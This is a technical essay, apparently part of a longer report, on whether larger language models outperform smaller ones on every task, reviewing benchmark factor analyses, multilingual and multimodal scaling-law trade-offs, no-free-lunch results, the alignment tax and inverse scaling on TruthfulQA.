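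The scoring scale can also change how much of the shared variance the largest factor explains. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. With raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then stretched the scale near the top and bottom, so that going from 90% to 95% counted for more than going from 50% to 55%. On this scale, the same scores produced three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance.

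Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the same public leaderboard, with more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and estimated how each factor changed with model size. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 on the study's scale. It also raised the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge, by 0.52. The effects on the other five specific factors were small, between −0.08 and 0.13.

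A negative effect on a specific factor doesn't mean larger models scored lower on that benchmark, because the general factor also contributes to the score. The larger models improved mainly through the general factor, with an extra gain in knowledge. The Gopher results were similar, with larger models making big gains on factual subjects. But many of the 4,000 models are variants of a few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

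The general factor also fits some subjects badly. According to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), models rank in nearly the same order on most subjects as they do on the general factor. College mathematics is the main exception, with a rank correlation of only 0.44. It was also one of the four MMLU subjects on which Gopher beat Chinchilla.

Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models with scores on five well-known tests, but also found signs that the general factor is getting weaker. In a separate analysis of four tests, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence of a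 decline at best.

When Krakauer removed the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative. Most of this effect is arithmetic, although he takes it as evidence of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. The component weighted all five tests nearly equally, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to about zero. A model whose remaining score is above average on one test must then be below average on at least one other. Even for tests with no real trade-offs, the average correlation would be about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24.

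Scores on MATH and GPQA, the tests that demand the most reasoning, still rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.59), as did scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and the coding test HumanEval (0.53). This suggests that models have strengths in groups of related tasks, although the evidence comes from just 19 models.

### Differences in date and developer

None of these correlations measures the effect of a larger training budget, because newer models differ from older ones in much more than compute. If newer models beat older ones on every test, scores will correlate across tests even if each test ranks models released in the same month differently. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Its results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models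 that far apart in the same order.

Adjusting for release date weakens the general factor but doesn't remove it. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on Zhu's first factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall. In Krakauer's data, the same kind of adjustment reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

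These adjustments can't separate compute from the other improvements, though. Training budgets have grown quickly over the same years, so removing the effect of date also removes much of the effect of compute. Zhu adjusted for both on 58 models with known training compute, and found that this did not weaken the general factor any more than adjusting for date alone. Zhu thinks this is probably because the two overlap, since later models also tend to be larger.

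Kearns adjusted for parameter count instead, which lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. He argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. That seems too strong, since size explained only 47% of the variation in his largest factor and the tasks were still clearly correlated after the adjustment. Some of the remaining correlation may be due to compute, which parameter count only partly reflects.

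Comparing models from different developers can also exaggerate the effect of compute, because a developer with a large budget may have better data and more experienced engineers too. Differences in developers' specialities have the opposite effect, because they weaken the correlations between tests. Claudiness, for example, separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's, but the larger model within each company's family could still score higher on every test, including mathematics.

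The choice of benchmarks probably strengthens the correlations as well, because tests on which newer models don't improve tend to fall out of use.

### Why a strong general factor does not guarantee dominance

Suppose a larger model outscores a smaller one on average, but its lead varies from task to task. Let g be the average lead divided by the lead's standard deviation across tasks. If the lead follows a bell curve, the larger model's chance of scoring higher on any one task is Φ(g), the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point g standard deviations above the mean. If the tasks are also independent, its chance of scoring higher on all n of them is Φ(g)ⁿ.

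| g | Chance of winning one task | Average losses in 50 tasks | Chance of winning all 50 | Chance of winning all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 7.9 | 0.02% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1.1 | 32% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.07 | 93% | 76% |

At g = 2, the larger model wins almost every task, but it has only about a one-in-three chance of winning all the tasks in a set of 50. At g = 3, it probably wins all 50, but it still has about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one task in a set of 200.

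g depends on how far apart the two models are and how strong the general factor is. Suppose the general factor accounts for 75% of the variance on every test, about the share in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and the other 25% is independent across tests. Two models one standard deviation apart on the general factor then differ by an average of √0.75, or 0.87, standard deviations on each test. Because each model has its own independent strengths and weaknesses, the difference varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25), or 0.71.

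Dividing 0.87 by 0.71 gives a g of about 1.2. The better model would then win 89% of tasks, so out of 50 it would lose five or six on average and win all of them only about 0.3% of the time. The models would have to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart to reach g = 3. The same general factor can therefore make the better model almost certain to win every task when the models are far apart, but leave frequent exceptions when they are close.

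A model that is weak on one vision test is probably weak on others, so real tasks are not independent. Suppose the 50 tasks fall into ten groups of five, and the larger model's lead is the same on every task in a group. At g = 2, its chance of winning all 50 rises from 32% to 79%, but when it loses one task, it also loses the other four in that group. The average number of losses is still 1.1.

The calculation also assumes that every exception comes from ordinary variation around the average lead. If more capable models are systematically worse at certain kinds of task, the larger model will still lose on them, however far ahead it is on everything else.

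## When a larger budget can turn a trade-off into dominance

A larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one on a task because of how its developer used the training budget, and a different choice at the same budget would have avoided the loss. Other losses would remain at any budget. Telling the two kinds apart requires considering every model a developer could train with a given amount of compute, not just the one released.

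### More compute adds options

A training budget is an upper limit, so a developer with ten times the compute can still train any model that was possible before and leave the rest unused. If R(C) is the set of all combinations of task scores that a developer can reach with compute C, then R(C′) contains R(C) whenever C′ is larger than C. The best reachable score on each task therefore never falls as the budget grows, and neither does the best reachable average.

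This guarantee covers what a developer could train, but the developer may train something else, for instance by adding a stage of training that weakens an ability the model already had. Also, for every small model, some model at the larger budget does at least as well, but it may be a different one for each small model.

A single model at the larger budget matches or beats every smaller-budget model on every task exactly when it reaches the smaller budget's ideal point, which is the set of best scores that any smaller-budget models achieve on each task. If the best smaller-budget scores are 80 for German translation and 70 for Chinese, from two different models, then a larger-budget model that scores 80 and 70 is at least as good as every smaller-budget model at both languages. One that scores 95 and 69 is not, because the best smaller-budget model at Chinese still beats it in that language.

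Beating one small generalist is easier, since the larger model only has to match that generalist's scores. Release tables like OpenAI's compare one generalist with another, so they test only this easier condition.

### Two tasks that share nothing

Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to a billion parameters, most of them on mixtures of two language pairs. The loss on each pair closely followed

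loss = β(f(p)N)^(−α) + floor,

where N is the number of parameters, p is the share of training examples that come from the pair, and f(p) is the share of the model's capacity that the pair effectively gets. The floor is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. For translation out of English, f(p) was roughly equal to p. A model that took half its examples from English to German was about as good at German as a German-only model half its size.

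A simplified version with β = 1, α = 0.3, f(p) = p and no floor shows the effect of extra capacity. The reducible error on each language is then (pN)^(−0.3), where N is the model's capacity relative to the smaller model's.

| Capacity N | German share | Chinese share | German error | Chinese error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | Not trained |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | Not trained | 1.00 |
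| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 0.68 | 1.32 |

At N = 1, no single model reaches the ideal point, an error of 1.00 on both languages. A model that splits its capacity evenly between them has an error of 1.23 on each. With twice the capacity, an evenly split model matches both small specialists, and with four times the capacity it beats them.

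The extra capacity doesn't help Chinese if nearly all of it goes to German. At N = 4 with a 90/10 split, the larger model's loss on Chinese is 1.32, compared with 1.00 for the small Chinese specialist. It is even worse at Chinese than the small even-split model, because it gives Chinese only 0.4 units of capacity and the small model gives it 0.5. To reach the ideal point, each language needs a share of at least 1/N. Only an even split works at N = 2, but any German share from 25% to 75% works at N = 4, and a 90/10 split works at N = 10.

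If both sizes use the same split, the larger model has lower error on both languages at any capacity. Doubling N cuts each error by 19%, whatever the value of p. The real translation models behaved similarly, since changing the mixture changed β but left α and the floor about the same. Families like Gopher's, all trained on the same mixture of text, therefore favour dominance most. A larger model trained on a different mixture is not guaranteed to do better on every task.

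### What each extra task costs

With K unrelated tasks, an even split gives each task a capacity of N/K, so a generalist needs K times the capacity to match K specialists. Training compute can grow even faster, because a standard model uses all its parameters on every token and each new task may also need its own training text. With K times the parameters and K times the tokens, the 6ND formula gives K² times the compute, or 100 times for ten tasks.

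In principle, a developer could use less compute by training K separate specialists and putting them behind a router, a small program that sends each question to the right one. This would take K times the compute, plus a little for the router, and would reach the smaller budget's ideal point without any assumption about scaling laws. The only requirement is that the router can identify the task from the question. For the 57 subjects of MMLU, a budget 57 times as large would always be enough. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, budgets will grow 57-fold in about two and a half years.

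Transfer reduces the extra capacity a generalist needs, because tasks that share skills don't each need separate capacity. If an even split gave each of two tasks the benefit of 70% of the model's capacity instead of 50%, the generalist would need only 1.43 times each specialist's capacity (1/0.7) to match them. Fernandes and colleagues found strong sharing of this kind when their models translated into English.

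Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated the price of adding languages to a general language model, using a scaling law with K languages:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β.

L is the loss on one language, L∞ is its floor, and D is the number of training tokens in that language. The fitted φ was 0.11, so each added language takes up some capacity. The fitted ψ was −0.04, so text in other languages partly substitutes for text in the language itself.

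According to this formula, a model with 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the training tokens can cover four times as many languages with no increase in loss on any of them. This takes about 3.8 times as much compute. A standard model that shared nothing between languages would need 16 times as much.

Four separate models that each covered a quarter of the languages would together take four times the original compute, so the single model saves only about 4% of the training compute. Its main advantage is size, since it can replace all four models but is only 1.4 times as large as one of them. These figures are averages, and Longpre and colleagues found that some languages with little training text, such as Urdu and Pashto, interfered with every other language they tested.

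Some apparent trade-offs can be removed without extra compute. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained models on one language pair with millions of examples and another, English to Chinese, with only 260,000. Raising the Chinese share of training from 10% to 20% improved the Chinese translations, but raising it further, up to 90%, gradually made them worse. The model saw the same few examples so often that it overfit, learning their details at the expense of new sentences. A developer who starts at 90% can improve both languages by cutting the Chinese share. In cases like this, the best small model at Chinese is not a Chinese specialist, so the ideal point has to use the best score from any model.

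### The trade-off inside the larger budget

A larger budget has its own ideal point, which is harder to reach than the old one. In the German and Chinese example, a specialist at N = 4 has an error of 0.66, while the even-split model has an error of 0.81. Changing the split to 60/40 lowers the German error to 0.77 but raises the Chinese error to 0.87. The even-split model's error is 1.23 times the specialist's at every capacity, although the difference shrinks from 0.23 at N = 1 to 0.15 at N = 4.

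In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use this kind of trade-off to argue for specialised systems. They reason that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads its energy over many. They think an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is highly unlikely to be better at either task than a specialist.

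This argument is sound for systems with equal budgets, but it gives no reason to expect a larger generalist to lose to a smaller specialist. In the example, the even-split model at N = 4 beats both specialists at N = 1. Goldfeder and colleagues also acknowledge that a generalist might match a specialist by routing each task to a dedicated part of itself, which is how the bundle of specialists works.

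Goldfeder and colleagues extend the argument to infinitely many tasks, where the energy available for each falls to zero. If the tasks were unrelated, no finite budget would be enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A comparison of two AI models, though, involves a finite list of tasks, many of which overlap.

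### Opposite answers to the same input

No training budget can make a model score perfectly on two tests that require different answers to the same question. In the translation experiments, Fernandes and colleagues put a marker at the start of each English sentence to tell the model which language to translate it into. Without the marker, the same sentence would have two correct outputs, one in German and one in Chinese. A model that answered in German with probability q could be right at most q of the time on the German test and 1 − q on the Chinese test, so the two scores could never add up to more than 100%, however large the model.

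The marker solves the problem because it turns one ambiguous input into two distinct ones. Ordinary prompts often lack such a marker. The date 3/4/2026 means March 4 in the United States and 3 April in Britain, so a model that sees only the date can't satisfy both an American and a British answer key. Likewise, graders may prefer short answers on one test and detailed answers on another, with nothing in the questions to show which they prefer. A larger model may be better at using faint clues, but it can't tell the two cases apart if the inputs are identical.

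### Running cost and speed

If an evaluator counts low compute use as a task, the larger model will usually do worse on it. A 70-billion-parameter model needs ten times as many operations per token as a 7-billion-parameter one, so it is usually also slower on the same hardware.

However, a developer can spend a larger training budget on a smaller model, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 7-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 after training on about 40 trillion tokens. It would need about 2.8 times as much compute as Chinchilla to train, but only a tenth as much to run. This is far outside the range of the experiments behind the formula, so the exact numbers are doubtful. Still, more training compute can plausibly produce a model that is as accurate as an earlier one and needs less compute to run.

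The ideal point remains unreachable because it combines the lowest inference compute of any small-budget model with the lowest loss of any. A model with 70 million parameters needs a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute to run, but the same formula gives it a loss of at least 2.56, even with unlimited training.

### All conceivable tasks

Dominance also becomes impossible if the set of tasks is broad enough. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.

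The proof constructs an environment in which the supposedly worse policy wins. If two policies behave differently, there is some sequence of events after which they choose different actions. The environment replays those events, then gives full reward forever after the weaker policy's choice and nothing after any other. The stronger policy therefore can't dominate the weaker one. Similarly, for any exam question on which a large and a small model disagree, someone could write an answer key that marks only the small model right, even if its answer is wrong.

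The no-free-lunch theorem is a stronger result, about average performance. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains several versions, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. In the simplest version for classification, the correct label for each input in a finite set is one of two options. A learning algorithm is trained on the correct labels of some inputs and predicts the rest. If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs outside its training set.

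For any unseen input, half of the label assignments that fit the training examples give it one label and half give it the other, so the examples provide no information about which label is correct.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last one. Every rule is therefore wrong half the time on average, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of what happened before.

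Under these assumptions, a model with an enormous training budget would do no better than a coin toss. A graph in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) shows a general-purpose classifier that does moderately well on every kind of problem. Every classifier's curve has the same area under it, so a classifier that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

The theorem doesn't involve a budget, and it applies just as well to a learner with unlimited compute. Goldfeder and colleagues' point about finite energy is therefore a separate argument, though they present it as another way of framing the theorem.

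The usual reply is that real tasks are not an even sample of all possible ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say the uniform average in effect assumes that learning is impossible, and they see no good reason to accept that assumption. They do accept a weaker result that needs no averaging, which is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

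*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the reply more precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Almost all randomly chosen data is incompressible, and the chance that a program can shorten it by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k). For 100 bits, that is less than one in 10²⁹. Real data sets, by contrast, compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, into images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still learned patterns that held for new examples, which suggests that very different real tasks share some structure.

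*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If simpler problems are more likely than complicated ones, some algorithms do better than others on average.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he never claimed real problems follow a uniform distribution. He objects that an uneven distribution doesn't by itself show which algorithm it favours. An algorithm does well only if its assumptions match the problems people give it, and someone has to show that they do.

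Tests by Goldblum and colleagues on number sequences provide some evidence of a match for larger models. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, assigned higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones, and its larger and better versions did so more strongly. If real tasks also tend to have simple structure, this tendency should help larger models on many of them at once, although number sequences are a narrow test of that idea.

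## How measured trade-offs change as models grow

If two tasks compete for capacity in a model, a larger model has more capacity for both. But larger models might divide their capacity differently or waste more of it, so researchers have to measure how the trade-off changes with size. Several groups have trained models of different sizes on mixtures of languages, or of text, images and sound, and compared them with models trained on a single language or type of data.

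### The effective share of a translation model

Fernandes and colleagues measured f(p), the effective share of a translation model's parameters that a language pair gets, by comparing models trained on a mix of pairs with models trained on one. If a mixed model with 500 million parameters translates English to German as well as a 200-million-parameter model trained only on that pair, the pair's effective share is 40%.

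They trained models at up to eight sizes, with German making up anything from none of the training examples to all of them. For each mixture, they fitted a curve of the form βN^(−α) plus a floor to the loss. Setting the mixed model's loss equal to a specialist's and solving for the specialist's size gives

f(p) = (β₁/βₚ)^(1/α),

where p is the language's share of the training examples, βₚ is the value of β for that mixture and β₁ is the value for the specialist. The model's size, N, cancels out, so the effective share is the same in a small model and a large one. It cancels only if α and the floor are the same for every mixture. When the researchers fitted each mixture separately, all the estimates agreed to within two standard deviations.

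For translation out of English, the effective share was close to p. Combining German with French gave much the same result as combining it with Chinese, even though German is more closely related to French. The effective share differed from p mainly when p was very small. A model that took only 5% of its examples from German was as good at German as a German specialist more than 15% of its size.

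Translation into English showed much more transfer. There, a language with 5% of the examples had an effective share of more than 30%. It isn't clear why the direction matters so much. The models may benefit from always writing in the same language, or they may share parameters more easily for reading several languages than for writing them.

Once f(p) is known, researchers can calculate the trade-off frontier for a model of any size from the scaling laws for single language pairs. Fernandes and colleagues predicted the German and Chinese frontier this way, and the measured results matched it almost exactly at every size. A standard measure of translation quality also rose almost in line with the fall in loss, so the pattern is not limited to loss.

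### Why the penalty shrinks when the share does not

Longpre and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in general language models, though their result looks different at first. Their 774 training runs covered models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained models on equal amounts of 4 to 50 languages. Adding languages raised the loss on each one, but the increase over a single-language model was smaller in larger models.

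Larger models also showed less interference between languages. Training on English alongside Chinese slowed the learning of Chinese, but less so in larger models. Training on Spanish helped models learn Portuguese, and that benefit grew modestly with model size.

A shrinking penalty is compatible with a constant share of capacity, as in the earlier German and Chinese example. If a generalist gives a task an effective share f, its loss is higher than an equally large specialist's by

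penalty = βN^(−α) × (f^(−α) − 1).

The part in brackets doesn't depend on model size. The part in front of it, the specialist's loss above the floor, falls as N grows, so the penalty falls too.

The formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted also has this structure, though they don't describe it in these terms. Its capacity term for K languages, A·K^φ/N^α, equals the term for a single-language model with K^(−φ/α) times as many parameters. Their published figures imply that φ/α is about 0.24, so each language effectively gets about 71% of the parameters in a model trained on four languages and about 39% in one trained on 50, whatever the model's size. The figures also imply that α is about 0.45, so the penalty falls by about 65% when a model becomes ten times larger.

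These shares are much larger than the 25% and 2% that each language would get if the languages had nothing in common. Much of what a model learns from text in one language evidently helps it predict text in another.

The two studies differ on whether similar languages share more. Longpre and colleagues trained two-language models on equal amounts of each language and counted how many tokens they needed to match a single-language model. Their score is zero if the two-language model needs twice as many tokens, and negative if it needs more. Language pairs averaged −0.23 when they shared a writing system and −0.39 when they didn't.

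One likely reason for the disagreement is training length. The translation models had hundreds of millions of sentence pairs per language and trained almost until they stopped improving. By then, any head start from a related language may have disappeared. The language models had trained on only 42 billion tokens when they were compared. The researchers also measured only some of the language pairs directly and used a statistical model to estimate most of the scores.

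### The price of more languages

The same formula shows how much a developer must spend to serve r times as many languages without a higher loss on any of them. To keep the capacity term constant, the number of parameters has to grow by a factor of r^(φ/α), or about r^0.24. To keep the data term constant, the tokens in each language have to change by a factor of r^(ψ/β), or about r^(−0.27). With r times as many languages, the total number of tokens grows by about r^0.73. Multiplying the growth in parameters by the growth in tokens gives

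compute needed ∝ r^0.97.

For four times as many languages, this gives the 3.8-fold increase in compute mentioned earlier, with 32% less text in each language.

An exponent so close to 1 means the compute needed is almost proportional to the number of languages. With ten times the compute, a developer could serve nearly 11 times as many languages, but the model would not get better at the original ones. If the developer only quadrupled the number of languages, a factor of about 2.6 in compute would be left for improving all of them.

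A larger model can therefore match or beat a smaller one on every language the smaller one covers, as long as the number of languages grows more slowly than compute. If a developer adds languages faster than that, the larger model will serve more languages but do worse on some or all of the old ones. Results for only the new languages would not show this decline.

The formula assumes equal amounts of text in every language and describes an average. In practice, developers use far more text in some languages than in others, and they can protect performance in English, for example, by accepting a larger drop in a less common language.

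### Competition between speech, images and text

Different media have less in common than different languages, at least in the form models receive them. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on text, speech, images, code and written descriptions of molecules. They converted everything to tokens and trained models on seven pairs of data types, with half the tokens from each type. They compared each mixed model with two models of the same size, each trained on one of the two halves.

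Their formula for the mixed model's loss is

L = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the total number of tokens. C is the most that the two types of data can help each other. The last two terms are the cost of competing for parameters and training. In a small model, competition outweighs C and the mixed model does worse. Competition shrinks as the model and its data grow but C stays the same, so at some point the mixed model should become better than the two separate ones.

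For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that reaching this point with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, just over 1% of Chinchilla's training budget. They then trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, using about 50 billion tokens for the largest. They report that the largest model passed the predicted point and did better than the separate models.

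Competition was also visible during training. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, predictions of speech stopped improving for about 15,000 steps while training continued on both media. Such pauses were rarer in larger models, which suggests that these models had enough capacity to learn both at once.

The prediction came true at more than four times the size of any model used to fit the formula, which is impressive. But it was tested in only one run with one pair of media, and the graph's caption appears to state the test for success backwards. The test also averages the two losses, so a mixed model would count as a success if its loss were 0.10 lower than the speech specialist's on speech but 0.04 higher than the text specialist's on text, even though it would be worse at text.

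### A newer test with separate scores for each medium

In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (October 2026), Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio, and measured the loss on each medium separately. The models had 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters.

In their formula, the effective number of parameters for a medium is

N × e^(c(1 − h)),

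where h is the medium's share of the training tokens. A negative c means that the other media take capacity away from it. The fitted values were −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. The table applies these values to a medium that makes up 10% of the training tokens. "Size-related loss" is the part of the loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.

| Medium | Effective share of the model | Extra size-related loss, at any size | How much of that extra loss remains at ten times the size |
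|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66% | 15% | 46% |
| Images | 47% | 47% | 32% |
| Audio | 19% | 71% | 48% |

The effective share is constant here because the researchers chose a formula that makes it constant, whereas Fernandes and colleagues tested whether it was constant by fitting each mixture separately. The formula has some indirect support because it also predicted results for three further runs, including one with a 12.6-billion-parameter model. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the actual ones.

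These results agree with the earlier study's findings that media compete in models of up to about 10 billion parameters and that this competition harms larger models less. They provide little evidence on whether competition turns into mutual help at around 28 billion parameters, because none of the new models was that large. The new formula also has no equivalent of C. Khandelwal and colleagues left it out because they think that, with unlimited data and capacity, training on other media shouldn't change how well a model can predict a given one. In their formula, increasing model size can bring the capacity penalty close to zero but cannot turn it into a gain.

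In the new study, some interference would remain even in an infinitely large model, because it makes the training data less useful. With a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel out the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. Training on more text can make up for this loss.

For images, whether an evaluator finds transfer or a trade-off also depends on which task they test. Overall, text interfered with learning from images, with a fitted effect of −0.58. When the researchers separated the two kinds of image task, text helped models describe images (+0.40) but hindered them in generating images (−0.72).

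Combining media seems to increase the compute needed much more than combining languages does. Suppose a developer wants one model, trained equally on text, images and audio, to match three specialists. Based on the fitted values, the model would need about 3.5 times the parameters of one specialist to make up for audio's lost capacity, and about 1.35 times as many tokens of each medium to make up for the interference in the audio data. Training it would take about 14 times the compute of one specialist, compared with three times for training the three specialists separately.

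A better balance between parameters and tokens would reduce the trade-off somewhat. The audio value is uncertain. It averaged −1.47 when the researchers left out one model size at a time, which would lower the total to about 11. A mixture of experts could in principle avoid much of the trade-off by reserving some experts for each medium, but Khandelwal and colleagues found no such division in their models.

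### Tasks that need two media at once

Some tasks require information from both media, such as judging whether a sentence correctly describes a photograph. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (September 2026), Ma and Narayanan tested what models need in order to learn such tasks. In one experiment, a model received an image of four digits and a recording of four digits. For one answer, it had to add a digit from the image to one from the recording and give the last digit of the sum. Neither digit alone gives any information about that answer.

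The researchers kept the number of images and recordings the same but varied how many came in pairs. Only pairs improved performance on the sum, and only after the model had seen about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. In another experiment, models had to say whether a sentence about two photographs was true. Half the runs needed more than about 2,550 paired examples to do better than guessing, and some never did.

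The older formula fits this pattern badly because its C is constant. Ma and Narayanan extended it to include the proportion of paired data and fitted it to runs in which less than half the data was paired. The extended formula's predictions for fully paired data were off by an average of 10.4%, compared with 3.2% for their best formula, which allows for a threshold.

This doesn't refute the predicted crossing at 28 billion parameters, because the main experiments kept model size fixed within each task, at between 476,000 and 210 million parameters. They also tested classification, while the older study measured token prediction. But they do show that size has limits, since a larger model trained on more images and more text could still do worse than a smaller one on a task that needs both. This could happen if only the smaller model had been trained on enough image-text pairs.

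There is good evidence that competition between media does less harm in larger models. The evidence that media start to help each other above a certain size is much weaker, and comes mainly from the single 30-billion-parameter run.

### The cost of training for helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers also train models to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests. This training can weaken other abilities, a loss researchers often call the alignment tax. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in 2022 on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had people compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then rewarded the main model for answers the second model rated highly.

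Afterwards, the small models did worse on a wide range of language tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on prompts without worked examples and did about as well as before on prompts with them. The improvement may therefore have come from better understanding what a question was asking for, which worked examples would also have made clear.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-4 in 2023. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the model averaged 73.7% before this kind of training and 74.0% after it. This fits the idea that large models lose little or no ability from the training, but a result for one model size can't establish a trend, and scores on some exams could have fallen even though the average didn't. Both results predate the much longer post-training that developers use today, so they are weak evidence about current models.

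A loss of this kind doesn't necessarily stop a larger model from outperforming a smaller one on every task. If the larger model leads by ten points on a test and loses two in post-training, it still scores higher, even if the smaller model loses nothing. The loss can reverse the result only where the larger model's lead was small, or where post-training affects the two models very differently.

### How far these results extend

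The translation models ranged from 20 million to a billion parameters, and a slow change in the effective share would be hard to detect over that range. If the exponent α were really 0.30 for a German specialist and 0.29 for an evenly mixed model, an effective share for German of 50% in the smallest model would fall to 44% in the largest and 35% in a model with a trillion parameters. Performance on German would still improve with size, because 35% of a trillion is far more than 50% of 20 million. But a generalist would need to be larger than the constant-share formula predicts to match a given specialist.

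The translation results also depend on having plenty of data. To allow for the overfitting they found when one language has few examples, Chen and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

loss = (kp)^(−α) + G(qp)^β + constant.

The first term falls as the language's share of training, p, rises. The second term rises with p, and G controls how strongly. In their fitted version, G is about 1.06 for a language with 260,000 examples, 0.10 for one with 4.6 million and close to zero for one with 10 million. The problem appeared at every model size they tested.

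Most of these studies also mixed all the tasks together throughout training, but the order can matter a great deal. When Ma and Narayanan put all the paired examples at the start, the model learned to add the digits but had forgotten how by the end of training.

Nearly all the measurements are of loss on tasks of the same kind, such as translating or predicting tokens. Even if German and Chinese each take a constant share of a model's capacity as it grows, proving theorems and writing in a friendly tone might not.

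## Tasks where scores fall with size, then sometimes recover

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one even when both trained on the same text in the same way, a pattern called inverse scaling. Competition for capacity can't explain this, because the larger model has more capacity for everything. The usual explanation is that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, which is sometimes the wrong answer.

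### Popular errors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception or superstition. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 350 million parameters answered only that you smash a mirror. The version with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the version with 175 billion answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

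Lin and colleagues call an answer like the last one an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely in the training text. GPT-3 also got 1241 × 123 wrong, but that error isn't imitative, because the training text doesn't make any particular wrong product likely. Better prediction should therefore fix the arithmetic but make the superstition more common.

People judged answers from four families of models. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest model in each family.

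| Family | Parameters | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million → 175 billion | 37.0% → 20.4% | 72.7% → 97.6% | 14.2% → 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million → 6 billion | 43.6% → 26.8% | 54.3% → 90.0% | 10.3% → 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million → 1.5 billion | 35.4% → 29.3% | 68.8% → 89.8% | 12.4% → 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million → 2.8 billion | 58.0% → 54.0% | 49.2% → 64.5% | 8.0% → 19.1% |

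The larger model gave fewer true answers in every family. But any answer that asserted nothing false counted as true, including "No comment", and much of the small models' truthfulness came from saying very little. The largest model beats the smallest in all four families when the score is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

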